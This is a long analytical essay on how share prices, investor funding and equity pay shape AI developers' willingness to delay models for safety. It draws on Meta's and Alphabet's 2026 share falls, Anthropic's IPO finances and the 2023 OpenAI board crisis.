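When Meta's share price falls, its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, becomes poorer. Meta lost $124 billion of market value after it published its results in October 2026 (Ingham, 2026, *Meta loses $124bn in value*). If Zuckerberg still owned 13.6% of the company, as he did when McRitchie sued, his share of that loss was about $17 billion. He lost more in an earlier slump, when Botros (2022) reported in Fortune that his net worth had dropped by over $70 billion in the year since he renamed the company. He was still extremely rich, though, so it is hard to know how much such losses influence him.

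When the share price falls, employees paid partly in shares lose money too. Meta (2026) recorded $7.7 billion of share-based pay in the second quarter of 2026. If the price falls by a third, the company must grant 50% more shares to offer a new engineer the same pay, which leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company.

A fall in the share price also makes acquisitions more expensive if the company pays for them in shares. A company worth $1.8 trillion can buy an $18 billion startup by giving the startup's owners about 1% of itself. If its value halves, the same purchase takes about 2%.

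Lenders may come to share shareholders' worries and charge higher interest. They have reason to be warier, because they get no extra profit if a risky project succeeds. S&P Global, which rates how likely companies are to repay their debts, gave Meta a negative outlook in the autumn of 2026. *S&P's negative outlook on Meta underscores the risks* (Estrada, 2026) connects the warning to doubts about when AI spending will pay off. But higher interest would do little to restrain Meta. It borrowed $24.9 billion in the second quarter, and an extra percentage point on that debt would cost about $250 million a year, a tiny fraction of what it spends on data centres.

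Finally, a low share price is embarrassing. It gives critics a number to quote, and journalists repeat it.

### Separating one announcement from other news

Share prices move every day for many reasons, so economists use event studies to estimate the effect of a particular announcement. They first work out how the company's shares usually move with the market. On the day of the announcement, they calculate

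abnormal return = *R* − (*a* + *bM*),

where *R* is the percentage change in the company's share price and *M* is the change in the whole market. The numbers *a* and *b*, which come from earlier trading, are the shares' usual drift and their usual sensitivity to the market. Suppose *a* is zero and *b* is 1.2. If the market falls by 1.2%, the shares should fall by about 1.4%. If they fall by 7% instead, the abnormal return is about −5.6%.

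Researchers then check whether a move that large is unusual for the company. They also prefer to average the results from many similar announcements, because the calculation removes the effect of market news but not of other news about the company. If a firm announces a big investment and a lawsuit on the same morning, for example, the calculation can't separate their effects on its share price.

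### From the metaverse to AI

Facebook changed its name to Meta in October 2021 to emphasise its plans for the metaverse, a virtual world that people would enter through headsets. In July 2022 it reported the first fall in revenue in its history. On 24 October, Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter Capital published an open letter to Zuckerberg, pointing out that Meta's shares had fallen by 55% in 18 months, compared with an average of 19% for its big technology peers (Fox Business, *Meta investor urges company to slash headcount, slow metaverse spending*).

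Gerstner asked Meta to cut its staff costs by 20%, reduce its capital spending on things such as data centres, and limit its metaverse investment to $5 billion a year. Payment Expert's *Time to get fit* (2022) quotes his complaint that "people are confused by what the metaverse even means". He wanted investors to be able to focus on the core business and breakthroughs in AI.

Altimeter owned only about 0.1% of Meta, according to Tech Newsday's *Altimeter wants Meta to cut spending and jobs* (2022), so it could not have forced these cuts through a vote. A large investor could probably have made the same points to Meta in private. Equity Mates interpreted the decision to publish them as a message in itself, meant partly for Altimeter's own investors.

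Meta released its results two days after the letter. Its shares fell 22% over the week and 70% for the year, according to Equity Mates. About two weeks later, Zuckerberg announced Meta's first mass layoffs, and he later called 2023 the company's "year of efficiency". The shares recovered strongly.

Meta might have cut jobs that winter even if its chief executive had ignored the share price, because its revenue had fallen and interest rates were rising. The timing of the cuts therefore does not prove that the market caused them. Gerstner himself wrote, in a passage that Quartz quotes, that many other companies had also drifted into excess when money was cheap.

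Investors became uneasy again in October 2025, and Meta's shares fell sharply, when the company said that its costs would rise steeply in 2026 as it spent more on AI. Spending was not the only bad news, as a one-off tax charge had also reduced Meta's profit that quarter. Morningstar's *Meta Earnings* attributes investors' doubts to "a scarring Reality Labs misallocation of capital" (Reality Labs makes Meta's headsets). Morningstar thought investors were too pessimistic and did not change its estimate of the shares' value.

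By then Reality Labs had lost more than $70 billion since late 2020, according to *Meta’s Reality Labs posts $4.4 billion loss in third quarter*. A year later Meta said it would move some of the division's budget to AI.

### Negative cash flow in 2026

Free cash flow is the cash a company's business generates minus what it spends on buildings and equipment. When it is negative, the company must draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta's business generated $32.8 billion and the company spent $34.9 billion on buildings and equipment, so its free cash flow was −$2.1 billion. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's First Negative Free Cash Flow Quarter Since Its 2012 IPO* (2026) cites an analyst who noted that this had not happened since Meta listed its shares.

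Alphabet's free cash flow was further below zero, at −$9.1 billion, after −$5.9 billion in the previous quarter (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Its capital spending was $51.4 billion, which Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, calculates as 121% of its operating cash flow. Alphabet had already raised $84.8 billion by selling shares in June.

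Both companies' shares fell the day after their results. The table shows each share price's percentage change minus that of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. This is the simplest kind of event study. The table also includes the carmaker Tesla, which reported on the same evening as Meta and cut its planned capital spending for the year from $25 billion to $20 billion.

| Company | Date in 2026 | Share price | S&P 500 | Difference in percentage points |
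|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 22 October | −7% | −1.2% | −5.8 |
| Tesla | 22 October | −3.1% | −1.2% | −1.9 |
| Alphabet | 29 October | −12.6% | −0.3% | −12.3 |

The figures for 22 October come from Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Sinks 694 Points as Meta Stock Slumps After Earnings*, and those for Alphabet come from the Associated Press's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026). Four out of five companies in the S&P 500 rose on the day Alphabet fell, so a general market decline cannot explain its loss. *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout* (Miller, 2026) puts that loss at nearly $500 billion.

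Both falls may partly reflect concerns other than AI spending. Alphabet confirmed its existing forecast for 2026, so investors already knew roughly what it planned for that year. But Google Search revenue grew by 12%, below the 15% analysts had expected, and some investors feared that AI was taking business away from the search engine. Luke Lango, a technology analyst, thought the market was punishing Alphabet for "funding the AI buildout with shareholders' money instead of its own cash". A fund manager blamed weakness in everything except the cloud business.

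Meta's case is even less clear. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that, hours before Meta released its results, a judge in New Mexico ordered it to pay $25 billion in penalties over an old privacy scandal. Its shares rose more than 5% in evening trading after the results, then closed 7% down the next day. Meta had raised only the lower end of its spending forecast, from $130 billion to $135 billion, and kept the upper end at $145 billion. The midpoint rose by $2.5 billion, but Meta's market value fell by about 50 times as much. If spending was the main cause, investors must have been worried about many future years of it, or about how little it would earn.

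Comparing Meta's shares with its sector understates the effect of its announcement, because Meta is a large part of that sector and the announcement dragged down other companies too. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as AI spending jitters spark tech sell-off* (2026) records a 3% fall in the sector that day, about four points less than the fall in Meta's shares. It also links a fall of more than 10% at GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, to Meta's spending plans.

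### Did Zuckerberg give in?

One interpretation is that even a founder with a majority of the votes eventually does what investors want, and that Zuckerberg still runs Meta because he listened to them. He announced layoffs within weeks of the letter and the collapse in the share price. He also turned towards AI, which Gerstner had called a better use of investors' attention.

The other reading is that Zuckerberg gave in on timing and kept spending. The best way to weigh the two readings is to compare Gerstner's requests with what Meta was doing four years later.

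| | Altimeter's request in October 2022 | Meta in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | At most $25 billion a year, down from $30 billion | $135–145 billion expected for the year |
| Metaverse | At most $5 billion a year | Reality Labs lost $8.6 billion in six months |
| Staff | Costs down by 20% | 66,775 employees in September, down from 83,553 in June 2022 |

Meta's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 alone was higher than the annual budget that Gerstner wanted to cut. Reality Labs' losses in the first half of the year were only about 1% lower than a year earlier, despite years of complaints about them. Headcount is down 20%, but share-based pay was 58% higher in the second quarter than a year earlier, so it is doubtful that staff costs have fallen as Gerstner wanted.

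Zuckerberg also did not slow down after Meta's shares fell in October 2025. The lower end of Meta's spending forecast for 2026 rose from $125 billion in April to $130 billion in July and $135 billion in October. Some of the increase may reflect higher component prices rather than greater ambition, since Meta (2026) gave those prices as the main reason for its April outlook. Meta also stopped buying back shares, on which it had spent $22.9 billion in the first half of 2025, even though shareholders often welcome buybacks. It laid off about 8,000 people in May.

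The second reading fits better, but Gerstner's letter was about a company whose revenue was shrinking. Meta's revenue was growing by 26% a year in late 2026, and a 7% fall worth $124 billion implies that the company had been worth almost $1.8 trillion. For much of the time between the two slumps, investors seem to have approved of the larger AI budget. Zuckerberg may have spent more when they were enthusiastic, so his record does not show what he would do if they turned against AI for several years. The market's influence is clearest in what he chose to cut. He laid people off and stopped buybacks but protected the data centres.

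Zuckerberg has also tried to protect his votes. In October Meta announced that it would give existing shareholders a new class of nonvoting shares, which would help it pay for AI. A committee of independent directors recommended the plan (Riley, 2026, *Meta beats on revenue and splits its stock with nonvoting shares*). According to Kiplinger, Meta also wanted to preserve Zuckerberg's voting control, which a proposed wealth tax in California might have weakened. By 19 November Meta had paused the plan because of a shareholder lawsuit in Delaware (方, 2026, *Meta擴大AI資本支出衝擊現金流 股價收跌3.27%*). Courts look harder at decisions in which a controlling shareholder has a personal interest, so the law may restrict Zuckerberg more when he secures his own power than when he spends shareholders' money.

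It is too early to tell how Alphabet will respond. Gerut reports that its capital spending is expected to rise from about $200 billion in 2026 to $300 billion in 2027, and the company promised more detail with its next results. A much lower figure for 2027 would be good evidence that the October fall mattered, if demand for its cloud services remained strong.

### What this implies for restraint

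Investors punished Meta for its metaverse spending because the costs were immediate and any earnings were many years away. Safety work that mainly protects outsiders looks even worse to investors, since the company may never earn anything from it. A founder who announced plans to spend $10 billion a year on such work should expect investors to react at least as badly as they did to Reality Labs.

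She could probably survive it, though. The hypothetical three-month delay has a net cost of $3 billion. Reality Labs lost $4.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $3 billion every two months, and Zuckerberg has kept it going for years. If he cared as much about preventing harm to strangers as he does about headsets, Meta's investors could complain but would be unlikely to stop him. The comparison somewhat understates how much investors would object to restraint, because they can at least hope that headsets will make money one day.

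When the market does press leaders to spend less, they will first cut whatever they value least. At a company whose founder is determined to build the most capable AI, that could be the safety team. This pressure may therefore reduce safety work but not the number of data centres.

But some kinds of restraint save money. Suppose the invented developer plans to spend $40 billion on data centres over the coming year, then delays both its next model and all of the construction by three months. If its investors require a return of 8% a year, postponing the spending saves about $0.8 billion, which reduces the net cost of the delay from $3 billion to $2.2 billion. In that year, the developer spends $10 billion less on construction and loses $5 billion in sales, so its free cash flow rises by $5 billion even though the company is worth less in the long run. Investors who are frightened by negative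 cash flow might welcome the delay.

Investors would be less pleased with restraint if the data centres were already built. Meta's buildings and equipment depreciated by $6.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and they would keep depreciating while a finished model waited for its tests. Withholding a model at that stage gives up revenue without saving much money. Investors are therefore more likely to tolerate a decision to build more slowly than a late decision to withhold a model, but withholding it may be the only option left once testers find something dangerous.

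Investors might not reward a company for building more slowly. Tesla's shares did worse than the market after it cut its spending plans, although it also reported much higher operating costs. Alphabet's experience suggests that investors want both lower spending and faster growth. If they expected a slower developer to lose future profits to its rivals, its share price could fall even as its cash flow improved.

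### The missing evidence on safety delays

Nobody appears to have documented how a company's share price responded when the company delayed an AI model for safety. The clearest examples of such delays are from OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither had listed shares at the time. Delays at listed companies can have other causes. Meta, for example, has not launched its Muse personal agent worldwide, but Riley says this is because Muse needs too much computing power.

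Even now that Anthropic is listed, one delay there might not settle the question. A $3 billion loss would be about 0.3% of the company's $965 billion valuation in May. Large technology companies' shares often move by more than that on an ordinary day, so the loss would probably not show up in an event study. A 5% fall would be visible, but it would mean investors expected many more delays or had learned something else. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to release also reveals that the company has built something very powerful, so the shares might rise.

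## Dependence on outside money and the threat of investor exit

When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, buyers paid about $93.5 billion for 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. Anthropic received about $91.6 billion of this from selling new shares, and existing shareholders received about $2 billion from selling 23.6 million of their own (Anthropic, 2026).

A developer that wants to hold back a model usually has much more to fear from investors refusing to provide new money than from shareholders selling their shares. When a shareholder sells to another investor, the company has as much cash as before, but when an investor refuses to buy new shares or to lend, the company goes without money it had hoped to spend. People often confuse the two when they talk about investors "leaving" a company.

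### Why selling may do little

Suppose the invented developer is worth $500 billion because investors expect it to earn $50 billion a year indefinitely and require a 10% return. It then announces the three-month delay, which costs $3 billion. Its value falls to $497 billion because investors now expect slightly less money from it. A shareholder who sells at the new price has already taken the loss, and the buyer can again expect 10%, so the sale adds no further penalty.

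Selling can do more if some investors refuse to own the shares at any price. *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner, 2001) models green investors, who won't own polluters' shares. Other investors then have to hold more of those shares, which concentrates their risk. They accept that risk only for a higher return, which raises the polluters' cost of capital. A polluter cleans up if the increase costs it more than cleaning up would. With realistic numbers, green investors had to control more than 20% of the money invested before any polluter changed.

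In standard portfolio theory, the extra return is roughly

*λσ*²*w* × *q*/(1 − *q*).

Here *q* is the fraction of investors' money that shuns the company, and *w* is the company's share of the stock market. The variance *σ*² measures the swings in its share price that do not follow the market, and *λ* is the extra return investors demand for each unit of variance. If *λ* is 2, *σ* is 40%, *w* is 1% and *q* is 20%, the extra return is 0.08 percentage points. The company's value falls from $500 billion to about $496 billion, and a new $10 billion data centre has to earn $1.008 billion a year instead of $1 billion. If half of all investors' money shunned the company, the extra return would be only 0.32 percentage points.

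In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated that ethical investors' actual boycotts in the United States affected the cost of capital by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, which is too little to change what companies build. They calculated that such investors would need more than 80% of all investable money to raise the cost of capital by a full percentage point.

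These models are about investors who object to harm, so their most direct implication for AI is that safety-minded funds will not slow a reckless developer by selling its shares. Investors who object to caution should have even less influence when they sell, because they mostly care about returns and have a reason to buy back a careful company's shares once they are cheap enough.

### Selling compared with voting

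Hart and Zingales, who described amoral drift, think shareholders often want more from a company than money. In *Exit versus Voice* (2022), they and Eleonora Broccardo compared two ways of acting on such wishes. Exit means selling the shares or boycotting the products, and voice means voting or otherwise pressing the managers to change. They found that if most investors care even slightly about other people, voice leads to the socially better outcome, while exit generally does not.

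A shareholder owns a millionth of the hypothetical developer and wants it to delay its model. If it refuses and she sells in protest, someone else buys her shares and the model comes out on schedule. If shareholders vote on the delay, her vote matters only if it decides the result. In that case, voting yes means giving up $3,000 to spare strangers $8 billion of expected harm, so she does not need to be exceptionally altruistic to do it.

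The argument assumes that most shareholders are at least a little altruistic and that their votes reflect it. But many people own shares through funds, whose managers compete for customers by earning high returns. The argument also assumes that shareholders can win a vote. At Anthropic, the founders hold most of the votes, so public shareholders can do little except sell, whether they want more caution or less.

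### When investors refuse new money

OpenAI's investors have openly made their funding depend on changes to the company's structure. In October 2024 they invested $6.6 billion, on terms that reportedly let them ask for the money back if OpenAI did not become a more conventional for-profit company within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to lead a further investment of up to $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, replacing investors' capped returns with ordinary shares.

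No shareholder vote or lawsuit could have put $20 billion at stake so quickly. But investors did not get everything OpenAI had proposed, and SoftBank paid even though the nonprofit stayed in control. OpenAI's managers also wanted to restructure, so the conditions may have helped them more than pressured them. The terms concerned investors' rights to profit, not the release of any particular model.

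A developer is vulnerable to pressure from investors because it has to keep buying computing power. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models, about four times the $2.4 billion it spent on serving customers (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). A company with such costs might be unable to train competitive new models if investors stopped funding it.

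A low share price makes raising money more expensive, just as it does acquisitions, but the company still gets the money. The danger is greater when investors doubt that the company will survive, because they may then refuse to buy shares at any price.

### What Anthropic has and what it owes

Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, thinks money will limit Anthropic more than its legal structure will. She told The Verge that the founders and trustees hold the power, so the public has to decide whether to trust them. But whatever they want to do for society, she said, the real constraint will be "the fact that Anthropic needs money" (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*).

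Anthropic now has a great deal of outside money. Besides the public offering, it sold $26.0 billion of nonvoting shares to seven of its suppliers and partners. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that it had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including a credit line. But it has also promised to spend far more than that over roughly two decades, mostly on computing. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives the amount due in the first 12 months.

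| Anthropic's finances | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Cash, short-term investments and credit line, 30 September 2026 | 146.6 |
| Received from the public offering, before fees | 91.6 |
| Received from suppliers and partners, before fees | 26.0 |
| **Total available** | **264.2** |
| Spending commitments due within 12 months | 70 |
| All spending commitments | 895.4 |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 |

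In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), Rohan Sharma, an adviser on AI standards, proposes a test of whether a company can afford its safety promises. Before approving a launch, the board would ask the finance chief to work out how a 90-day delay would affect cash, computing bills and obligations to customers. If the delay would cause a financial crisis, the company has a formal power to pause but cannot use it in practice.

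Anthropic would pass this test easily. Earning nothing for three months would be far worse than delaying one model. If that happened and Anthropic still had to pay a quarter of the year's $70 billion, it would use $17.5 billion, or less than 7% of the money available. Salaries and other bills would add to the total, but the company still wouldn't be close to running out of money. The invented developer's $3 billion delay would use little more than 1% of that money.

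Anthropic also depends less on investors than its reputation for burning cash suggests. Mowshowitz calculates from the first version of the prospectus that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that in the first half of 2026 its operations brought in about $3.45 billion more than it spent on running them and buying equipment.

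Whether Anthropic is profitable depends on which costs one counts. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) quotes the company attributing the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of expensive computing rented at short notice and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Excluding that charge and share-based pay, Anthropic's margin was 15%, or about $2.5 billion, somewhat better than early reports suggested. But share-based pay is a real cost to shareholders, even though it uses no cash.

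A long slowdown would be much harder to pay for. Tully finds that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of the $630 billion in computing contracts and leases that he examined, but its customers can mostly cut their use at little or no notice. Kahn quotes the prospectus, in which Anthropic tells investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, highlights the filing's warning that if Anthropic fails to meet some of them, it could also default on others, have to repay debts early and lose access to computing.

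Suppose that in a few years Anthropic's annual computing bill has reached $150 billion but its revenue is still at the third-quarter rate, about $68 billion a year, because it has held back its best models. Its computing costs alone would exceed its revenue by $82 billion a year, which would use up $264 billion in a little over three years. It would need new investors well before then, and they could set conditions, as OpenAI's did.

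So Lipton is probably wrong about a single delay and right about a policy of falling behind. But Anthropic partly created the constraint she describes. The hypothetical developer reduced the cost of its delay by postponing construction, and Anthropic gives up that option whenever it signs a contract it can't cancel. It might be able to rent unused capacity to someone else, but if it rented to a rival, the race would hardly slow down.

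On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure," he said, in remarks reported in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first* (2026). He argued that the listing strengthened this resolve by improving the company's finances. The figures support his argument for the next year or two, and the founders' votes protect him from dismissal by public shareholders. But only nine months before the listing, when it had tens of billions of dollars and no public shareholders, Anthropic had weakened its earlier promise to pause. Competition explains that decision better than a shortage of cash does.

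Roberto Tallarita told NPR that if safety decisions hurt profits, the share price will react and investors will have reason to press the company. If investors lack the votes to force a change and the company doesn't need new money, that pressure amounts to complaints and a lower share price, both of which Zuckerberg has endured for years at Meta. The pressure would become much more serious if Anthropic had to sell shares again.

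### Investors who might want restraint

Some investors could have their own reasons to favour caution. Seven suppliers and partners bought nonvoting shares in Anthropic: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. They would probably tolerate a delayed release, because Anthropic would still owe them for computing while it ran more tests. They would have more reason to object if Anthropic wanted to build more slowly. Rijo puts Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud business at $121.3 billion, more than four times what the seven companies together paid for their new shares.

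Google and Microsoft might also gain customers from Anthropic if it waits, since Google sells its own Gemini models and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI. Both could therefore accept a delay at Anthropic alone much more readily than one that covered the whole industry.

Large diversified funds have a better financial reason to care about safety, since an AI disaster would damage the other companies they own. Several joined Anthropic's $65 billion funding round in May, including Capital Group, Fidelity, Blackstone, Baillie Gifford and GIC, which manages much of Singapore's reserves and co-led the round. The judge in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* held that directors have no duty to protect such investors' other holdings, but the investors can still ask them to.

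A fund's interest in a delay depends on what it owns. The fund in the earlier example, with 5% of every listed company, avoided $200 million of expected losses on its other shares. It would gain from the delay as long as it owned less than about 6.7% of the developer. A fund that has deliberately made a big bet on AI may own more than that. Because a rival might release an equally dangerous model anyway, a fund would do better to press every developer at once.

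Investors cannot count on insurance to cover their losses from a catastrophic AI incident. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover one. Selling Anthropic's shares would not protect investors either, because the disaster would also hit the rest of their portfolios. In the extreme case of human extinction, which Amodei and others take seriously, every investment would become worthless. An investor who worries about this has a strong reason to try to influence the company and almost no reason to sell.

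Diversified investors have so far shown little sign of putting such worries ahead of growth. Those who funded Anthropic in May did so three months after it said it would no longer always pause alone, so the change evidently did not deter them.

### Whether the prospectus selects patient investors

Anthropic describes its public-benefit duty and its trust on the cover page of its prospectus, and Mills counts over 90 pages of risk factors, including the possibility of existential risk to humanity. Investors who objected to a company giving up profit could therefore have stayed away. Those who bought might be more patient than average, or at least have less cause to complain when a delay comes.

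Demand was strong. Anthropic priced the shares above its initial range (Manasvi, *Anthropic IPO breaks records, raises $81.3 billion at $83 per share*, 2026). The $81.3 billion excludes the extra shares that the banks later took up. The shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price, at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion (The Straits Times, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026).

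That demand is weak evidence that investors are patient, however, because people would also have rushed to buy if they had dismissed the warnings as legal boilerplate or never read them. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He adds that the company's central plan is to use AI to speed up its own AI research, and that it tells investors it will lose to its rivals if this plan fails. Buyers who believed that passage were betting that Anthropic would develop AI quickly.

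Any selection will also fade as the shares change hands. Someone who bought at the first day's opening price of $111.50 had lost 13% by the close, and may have been hoping for a quick gain. Index funds buy whatever is in the index, regardless of a company's mission. Shareholders who did buy for the mission have little power to enforce it. Sharma notes that to sue over the trust agreement, outside investors must together hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year beforehand and keep them until the case ends.

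## Equity pay and employees who can leave

Employees at AI companies are usually investors too, because much of their pay comes in shares or in options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. They can hurt the company far more by leaving than an ordinary shareholder can by selling.

Suppose an engineer at the invented developer earns $400,000 a year and owns 40,000 shares worth $100 each. If a delay cuts the share price by 10%, she loses $400,000, a full year's salary. But the developer is worth $500 billion, so a one-off cost of $3 billion should cut the share price by only 0.6%. She would then lose $24,000, or about three weeks' pay.

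Options would expose her to much larger losses. An option to buy a share at $80 is worth $20 if she uses it today. If the company had paid her $4 million in these options instead of shares, she would have 200,000 of them, and the 10% fall would cost her $2 million.

Options also reward gambling. Suppose a rushed release has an even chance of raising the share price to $150 or cutting it to $50. Shareholders gain nothing on average, but each of her options would be worth either $70 or nothing, an average of $35 instead of $20.

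Unlike a diversified fund, the engineer has most of her wealth in one company, so she gains little when a delay prevents an accident that would have hurt other companies. She might not mind a brief dip in the share price if she plans to keep her shares for years, but she would mind a lot if she were about to sell.

### Do executives with larger stakes give less?

Executives' shares give them the same reason to dislike restraint. Cheng, Hong and Shue (2013), in *Do Managers Do Good with Other People's Money?*, used a change in US tax law to test whether a larger stake makes executives less generous. In 2003 Congress cut the top tax rate on dividends from 35% to 15%, so executives who owned shares kept more of whatever their company paid out. In the paper's model, the weight that a manager puts on these payouts is

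*ω* = *α*(1 − *τ*)(1 + *η*),

where *α* is the fraction of the company she owns, *τ* is the dividend tax rate and *η* measures how closely shareholders monitor her. Leaving monitoring aside, an executive with 1% of the shares kept 0.65 cents of each dollar of dividends before the tax cut and 0.85 cents afterwards.

The model predicts that executives with medium stakes would cut unprofitable social spending the most. The tax cut would barely affect executives with tiny stakes, and those with large stakes would already have had little such spending to reduce.

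Cheng and colleagues sorted 503 large companies into thirds by the share of each company that its top five executives owned. The median share was 0.1% in the lowest third, 0.3% in the middle and 2.1% in the highest. They measured each company's social responsibility with a commercial rating that subtracts the company's failings from its strengths in areas such as employee relations and the environment.

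The average rating fell from 0.66 in the four years before the tax cut to 0.33 in the four years from 2003. By the end of 2004, ratings in the middle third had fallen by 0.32 points more than in the lowest third and 0.49 points more than in the highest. These differences are modest compared with the standard deviation of about 2.2 points in the middle third, and the difference from the lowest third was only weakly significant.

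Cheng and colleagues also compared companies where shareholders' proposals for stricter governance narrowly passed with companies where they narrowly failed. In the year of the vote, ratings grew by about 0.6 points less where the proposals passed. This suggests that closer monitoring, as well as a larger stake, makes managers less generous.

The evidence is not very strong. In an earlier version, Cheng, Hong and Shue (2012) compared only low and high ownership, and predicted and found a larger fall where executives owned less. They also estimated the effect of a close vote at about 2 points. The prediction changed between drafts, which makes it easier to doubt, although the version published in 2023 kept the new prediction and also found that share prices rose more in the middle group.

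The results apply only to the last dollar of social spending, and spending that is wasteful for shareholders may still be good for everyone else. If executives behaved as the model predicts, safety work that mainly protects outsiders would be among the first things they cut.

### Paying executives for safety

In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2021), Bebchuk and Tallarita argue that corporate leaders have almost no reason to favour outsiders at shareholders' expense. The median chief executive of the 500 largest US companies received nearly $12 million a year, and on average shares and options made up more than 60% of these executives' pay. Most cash bonuses also depended on financial targets.

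Bebchuk and Tallarita examined 20 companies whose chief executives sat on the board of the Business Roundtable, an association that pledged in 2019 to serve everyone a company affects. Only three of the 20 tied the chief executive's bonus to a measured benefit for anyone besides shareholders. At Marriott, employee satisfaction counted for 1% of the chief executive's pay and guest satisfaction for 2%.

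Directors had similar incentives, receiving an average of 56% of their pay in equity. Bebchuk and Tallarita also cite an estimate that a contested election costs the median sitting director between $1.3 million and $2.9 million in future income. People the company might harm have no such influence over directors' careers.

A board could try to correct this by paying executives for safety, as some companies already do for social and environmental goals. In *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) found that just over half of 97 very large US companies tied some of the chief executive's pay to such goals. Only 27% of those companies disclosed how much pay depended on the goals, and for most of these it was between 1.5% and 3%.

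A safety bonus worth 2% of a chief executive's pay would be too small to matter. If he earns $12 million, 60% of it in shares, the bonus would bring him $240,000, while a 10% fall in the share price would cost him $720,000 on that year's award alone.

A larger bonus would lead executives to concentrate on whatever it measured and neglect the rest. A bonus for completing safety tests, for example, might encourage a company to run many easy ones. Bebchuk and Tallarita also warn that outsiders can seldom check whether executives met their goals, so a friendly board can use the bonus to disguise a pay rise.

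Some evidence suggests that tying pay to social goals can work. *Feet to the Fire*, a Stanford review, cites research by Kadach, Ormazabal and Reichelstein (2023), who found that emissions fell after companies tied pay to climate goals. But a company can measure its emissions much more easily than the chance that its model will cause a disaster. A ProMarket article responding to Bebchuk and Tallarita argues that weakening the link between pay and financial results may matter as much as adding a social goal. An AI developer could do this by paying its leaders less in shares and more in cash.

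### OpenAI's board and its staff

OpenAI's directors in November 2023 had few of the incentives that Bebchuk and Tallarita describe. They apparently owned little or no equity in the business, according to Fried and Reiter, and investors could not vote them out. Their legal duty was to the mission, not to profit. OpenAI had also told investors to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

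On Friday 17 November, OpenAI's board told Sam Altman in a video call that it was dismissing him as chief executive and as a director. Greg Brockman, the board's chair, was not on the call. The other four directors were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive; and Tasha McCauley of the RAND Corporation. They said publicly that Altman had not been consistently candid with them. Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft, which owned 49% of the business, learned of the decision only moments beforehand.

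Altman was fired when investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023) relayed a report that the deal was now in doubt. The investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of shares from employees and others, according to Best of AI's summary of reporting by The Information. If all of that had gone to the 770 staff, they would have received an average of $1.3 million each.

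Over the weekend, Microsoft, Thrive and OpenAI's senior managers pressed the directors to bring Altman back. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told them it could not be their duty to let the company die. One director answered that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". On Sunday the board appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there.

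By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). In the letter, quoted in 6abc's *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit*, the employees wrote that they "may choose to resign" and that Microsoft had promised jobs for all of them. Sutskever signed the letter three days after helping to dismiss Altman. Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce also tried to recruit OpenAI's staff, according to Jones (2023) in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*.

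Altman was chief executive again by late Tuesday. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the share sale was proceeding again.

### Why the board acted and why it lost

People still disagree about why the directors dismissed Altman. Fried and Reiter think the directors acted at least partly because they feared he was releasing products too quickly and telling them too little about it. For example, the directors reportedly learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened. Altman had also clashed with Toner over a research paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's.

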